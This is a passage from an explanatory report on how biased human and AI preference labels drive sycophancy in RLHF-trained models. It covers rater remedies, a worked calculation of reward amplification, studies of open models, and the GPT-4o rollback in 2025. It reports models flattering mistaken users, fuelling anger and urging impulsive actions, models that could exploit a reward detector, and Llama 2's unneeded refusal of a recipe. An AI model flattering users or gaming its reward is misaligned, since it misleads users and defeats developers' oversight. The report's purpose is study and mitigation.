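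Separate questions do not guarantee separate judgements, though, and they do not help people who cannot spot an error. Hosking and colleagues found that irrelevance affected crowdworkers' marks for accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created answers with deliberate flaws and found that people rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately improved the judgements of AI evaluators but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers.

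Changes to the comparison may achieve more than training if someone has already checked the facts. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' van game, showing people the relevant numbers worked about as well as training them. This is one of the few results that can be compared with training, though the two methods were tested in separate experiments. With checked claims beside each answer, raters would see that trees are dangerous in a storm before they read any praise for the user's reasoning. But a fact-check can be wrong or miss the most important claim.

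Another option is to show raters an AI-written critique. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) found that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI critics of computer code sometimes described bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Both experiments used much weaker models than today's, so critiques may now be more useful, but they may also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

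A critique can direct the rater to a particular sentence, much as Poonsiriwong and colleagues' live alerts directed users to a particular reply. But if raters saw a critique of only the flattering answer, they would know which one to reject, so they should see critiques of both answers.

Giving raters more time might also help. Horter and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people are more prone to biased thinking under time pressure. The professional translators in the Yandex study took longer than the assessors and found more errors, but the groups also differed in other ways. Extra time is unlikely to help a rater who has no way to check the answer.

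### The rater-state hypothesis

Some bias may come from raters' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained exposure to distressing material could make raters favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this in preference labelling. They base the hypothesis on research into emotion and on reports of psychological strain among content moderators, who sometimes work for the same suppliers as raters.

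If the effect exists, collecting more labels would not remove it. Suppose that strain affects 20% of labels and makes a validating answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those cases. That answer will win 3 percentage points more often overall (0.20 × 0.15), whether there are a thousand labels or a million. Raters who work under the same conditions may also agree with each other, so ordinary agreement checks could miss the problem.

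Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for validation will increase with the amount of distressing content they have seen. Only developers and their suppliers have the records needed to test this. A correlation would not be enough, since raters who handle many messages about grief or abuse may choose comforting answers because those messages call for them. A better test would randomly assign raters to different schedules and then give them all the same pairs of answers to compare. If the hypothesis is right, breaks and a change of work might reduce the preference more than further training on flattery would.

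### Cost, reach and evidence

The table compares these methods with rater training, whose effects on judgements of AI text have so far been small.

| Method | Cost compared with training | What it can correct | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding names | Much lower | Influence of reputation | Good for human and AI labels, indirect for rival models |
| Randomising order | Much lower | Advantage of one position | Follows from the design, but leaves noise in individual labels |
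| Uniform layout | Low once the display exists | Preference for lists, headings and bold type | Little direct testing |
| Hiding the user's opinion | Higher if people must rewrite prompts | Rewards for agreeing with the user | Untested on raters in these studies |
| Style adjustment | Low | Length, layout and tone in rankings | Many real votes, but no randomised test |
| Reweighting labels | Low if the AI judge is reliable | Biases the judge can recognise | Large gains on simulated labels |
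| Removing inconsistent raters | Depends on how many labels are lost | Unstable or careless ratings | Changes verdicts, with unknown effect on accuracy |
| Separate scores | Slightly more time per pair | Tone making up for errors | No significant gain for crowdworkers |
| Fact-checks and critiques | Higher on long projects | Errors that raters would miss | Encouraging, but not from tests of flattery |
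| Less distressing schedules | Potentially high | Effects of strain | Hypothesis only |

Training takes a rater's time once, while a task change such as fact-checking can take time on every pair. For someone who labels 2,000 pairs, a two-hour course adds less than four seconds per pair, whereas an extra minute of fact-checking on every pair adds 33 hours in total. A developer could reduce the added time by requiring the check only for pairs in which the user makes a factual claim or the two answers contradict each other.

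Hiding names and randomising order take little enough effort to use everywhere, including in any trial of rater training. Training is still the more natural remedy when raters misunderstand the standard.

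## Would better-trained raters produce less agreeable models?

Better-trained raters would probably make a model somewhat less agreeable if the developer trains it mainly on their labels. In theory, a small change in raters' choices can have a large effect, because RLHF magnifies whatever preference the labels contain. But a study of three open model families found that most of their sycophancy appeared before preference training began. Users' feedback can also make a model more agreeable, even if its raters are well trained.

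### How a small preference becomes a large one

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which Chatbot Arena also uses to rank models. It gives the probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2:

P = logistic(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. A developer fits the rewards to the labels, which amounts to using the formula in reverse:

r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P))

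If raters choose the flattering answer about the oak 60% of the time, its reward will exceed the correction's by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. If they split evenly, the rewards will be equal.

RLHF then adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. The penalty weight β has nothing to do with the β for raters' reliability in the label-reweighting method. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. For any two answers, the rescaling cancels out:

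new odds = old odds × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) start from this standard result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, though their β is the inverse of the one here.

The table shows the effect when β is 0.1. The last column assumes that the model originally gave the flattering answer 10% of the time and the correction 90% of the time.

| Raters who choose the flattering answer | Reward difference | Odds multiplied by | Flattering answer after RLHF |
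|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 58 | 87% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 52% | 0.080 | 2.2 | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 48% | −0.080 | 0.45 | 5% |

The multiplier is the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, so with β = 0.1 the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. With a much heavier penalty, such as β = 1, it would be only 1.5.

Training that reduced raters' choice of the flattering answer from 60% to 52% would prevent most of the damage, but the model would still flatter twice as often as it did before RLHF. For RLHF to reduce flattery, raters have to choose the correction more than half the time. A five-point improvement would achieve this if raters started at 52%, but not if they started at 60%. A developer checking whether its raters choose flattery more than half the time would need about 2,400 independent judgements for a margin of error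 of two points.

Even the modest biases in earlier sections could therefore matter. A six-point preference, about the largest that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature, multiplies the odds by 11. In the example based on Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about strained raters, the three-point effect would turn an even split into 53% and multiply the odds by 3.3.

The calculation also makes training that only increases suspicion look less harmful. Programme A, the invented example of such training, made the rater less accurate, but they still accepted 78% of good agreeable answers and only 40% of bad ones. A reward model that could distinguish good agreement from bad would penalise the bad and strongly reward the good.

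Accurate labels can teach a model to agree with everyone if the reward model cannot judge whether the user is right. If the agreeable answer is better in 80% of pairs, for example, even a perfect rater will choose it in 80% of them. The reward model would then learn only that raters usually prefer the agreeable answer.

### What the calculation leaves out

The multiplier of 58 comes from a calculation that assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that fits them perfectly, so it is not a forecast for a real model. A real reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and must estimate how raters would judge answers they never saw. It might score the flattering answer about the oak based on how raters judged similar answers about other subjects. The language model also has limited capacity, and the developer stops training before the model reaches the ideal solution.

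Real models also choose among many more than two answers. If raters like a warm correction better than either answer about the oak, RLHF could make both answers less common. And strong optimization for reward may produce answers that the reward model scores too highly for reasons unrelated to rater bias.

The effect also depends on how often the model originally gave the flattering answer. If it did so once in 1,000 attempts, a 58-fold increase in the odds would raise the rate to only about 5.5%. Shapira and colleagues argue more generally that RLHF has little agreement to amplify when a model is already confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes.

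### When agreement earns more reward

Shapira and colleagues extend the analysis from two answers to all the answers a model might give. They prove that RLHF makes a model agree with a mistaken user more often exactly when the average of exp(reward / β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. When β is small, the highest-scoring answers dominate this average, so a few very persuasive flattering answers can outweigh many that score poorly.

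Raters' average choices may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will do. Suppose that nine out of ten agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, yet its average reward is 0.09 lower than the correction's. If the penalty is so heavy that the model can barely change, it will agree slightly less. If β is 0.1, the odds of agreement will rise about 52-fold, because the model can drop the bad answer and give the other nine. To predict the effect of rater training, a developer should look at the most appealing flattering answers as well as the average.

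Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took questions from collections of trivia and common misconceptions, then added either a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to the model's previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

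Agreement earned a higher average reward on about 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. Optimising for reward can thus make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what the reward model has learned about each kind of question.

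These results may partly reflect fluency bias. For the agreeing answers, the researchers instructed the model to support the user, which could have made those answers more encouraging and less hedged, and they did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct. In one, the user asked for the model's favourite colour and guessed blue.

The researchers suggest that bias will be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. A developer could test this by having other raters label the same conversations. Using separate raters might reduce the bias without training them, except where a rater shares the prompt writer's mistake.

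Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that would stop RLHF from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a mistaken user. In the oak example, where 60% of raters chose flattery, that amount is 0.405, which equals the advantage the raters gave the flattering answer. This could work even if the raters stayed biased, but the developer would need to know when users are wrong and to detect agreement reliably. They did not test the correction on a model, and they warn that a model could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

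### Training on preferences and confidence

Raters' preference for confident answers could affect a model in the same way. Hosking and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B, which was not. When the two models' answers received similar quality scores, people rated Llama 2's as more assertive. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have increased assertiveness more than quality.

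The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two models also differed in size and training data. Command had also learned from human preference scores, though by another method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preferences. Llama 2 was not always confident, either. When the researchers asked it how to make sloe gin and did not specify a tone, it warned that doing so might be illegal and advised against it. When they told it to be assertive, it enthusiastically offered a recipe. RLHF may have made the model better at adopting whatever tone it was told to use.

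Command's answers show that a model can score well on quality while sounding less confident. Trained raters could encourage such answers if they learned to reward justified doubt, but they would also have to mark down unhelpful caution like Llama 2's.

### Sycophancy before preference training

The strongest evidence against relying on better labels comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). Yang, Zehr and colleagues studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning. Next, in preference training, they learned directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without the separate reward model used in RLHF.

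The researchers ran three tests of sycophancy on every copy. The first measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when a user objected. The second measured how often it sided with an opinion the user had just expressed, where 50% would be neutral. The third covered personal advice and similar requests, and combined measures such as emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. Each cell shows the base model's score, then its scores after fine-tuning and after preference training.

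| Test | SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) | Tülu 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 65.9% → 53.4% → 48.0% | 78.4% → 60.5% → 63.8% | 59.0% → 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 71.4% → 91.8% → 91.8% | 71.6% → 79.6% → 81.8% | 72.1% → 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Sycophancy in advice | 41.2% → 76.6% → 74.2% | 52.9% → 83.9% → 87.9% | 47.5% → 74.5% → 73.7% |

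In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. The average change across all nine was an increase of about 0.25 percentage points.

The earlier stages made far more difference. On open-ended requests for advice, the base models emotionally validated the user in 22 to 30% of answers, and the fine-tuned models did so in 65 to 84%. The rate for answers written by people was 19%. Many of the base models' answers were incoherent, but even among the coherent ones the rate was only 37 to 47%. Some of the increase may not be a fault, because validation can be deserved.

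One of the largest later increases also had little to do with raters' preferences. OLMo 3 went through a final stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can verify. During this stage, its rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, a bigger increase than preference training produced in any of the nine comparisons.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded a model's internal activity as it gave agreeing and disagreeing answers, calculated the average difference between the two, and scored other text by how strongly it produced that difference. Preference data scored about the same as fine-tuning data for SmolLM3, higher for OLMo 3 and lower for Tülu 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from fine-tuning.

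This part of the evidence is weaker than the test scores. The highest-scoring dataset for Tülu 3 consisted of mathematics problems, including one about the cost of a Mr Johnson taking his children to a swimming pool. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring data often contained named people and cheerful words, so the pattern may reflect a pleasant tone as much as sycophancy. The number of examples is also only a rough guide to their influence. A preference pair directly trains the model to favour one of two answers, and may have more effect than one example answer.

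Chosen answers produced more of the pattern than rejected ones in all three families. The preference data therefore seemed to push the models toward agreement, as Shapira and colleagues' theory would predict, but not strongly enough to raise most test scores. The theory allows for such mixed results because it predicts that training will increase agreement on some prompts and reduce it on others.

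### Do these results apply to human raters?

Yang and colleagues' results may be weak evidence about human labels, because the preference data may not have come from human raters. One of SmolLM3's preference datasets has two versions of the Qwen3 model in its name, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. This suggests the developers paired answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one, in which case no rater had to choose between them. A model trained on labels from people who like flattery could change much more.

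Human preferences may also have influenced the earlier stages. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so the new models could have picked up raters' preferences by imitating the larger ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot trace this influence. They also studied only small models, and the results may differ for larger ones.

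Even if preference training did not cause most of the sycophancy, better labels might help to remove it. On the test of whether models abandon correct answers, preference training lowered the sycophancy scores of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 by more than five points each. Labels that more consistently favoured warranted corrections might have lowered them further. The study compares stages of training, not better and worse labels within one stage, so we cannot tell from it how large that improvement would be.

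For a direct test, a developer would give the same pairs of answers to trained and untrained raters, then train a separate reward model on each group's labels. The developer would use each reward model to train a copy of the same starting model, and compare the two resulting models both on questions where the user is right and on questions where the user is wrong. Repeating the process with several random starting points would help separate the effect of the labels from chance. Labels that follow the guidelines more closely do not necessarily produce a better model, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in the van game.

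The results also give developers a reason to train the people who write or select example answers, not only those who compare the model's answers. If almost every example validates the user, the model will learn to do the same before any rater compares its answers. In these three families, however, much of the fine-tuning data came from other models, so instructing human writers would not be enough, and someone would have to review and filter that data.

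### The GPT-4o rollback

Rater training also does not change other sources of reward. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that became notorious for sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

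The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. OpenAI said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

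OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its reward signals, but an invented example shows how users' ratings could cancel out the benefit of better raters. Suppose that after training, raters choose the flattering answer only 48% of the time, which gives the correction an advantage of 0.080. Users' feedback gives the flattering answer an advantage of 0.405, equivalent to being preferred 60% of the time. If the developer weights raters' rewards at 80% and users' at 20%, the flattering answer leads by 0.017 (0.2 × 0.405 − 0.8 × 0.080). With β at 0.1, the odds of the model giving that answer rise by about 19%, even though the raters preferred the correction. The developer could reverse this by giving users' ratings less weight, but training the raters would not change those ratings.

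Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers also said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, though they did not specifically identify sycophancy. The company's formal evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI gave more weight to those results than to the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

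More training might have helped the testers name the problem, but OpenAI would still have had to put their judgement ahead of the users' approval. After the rollback, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good.
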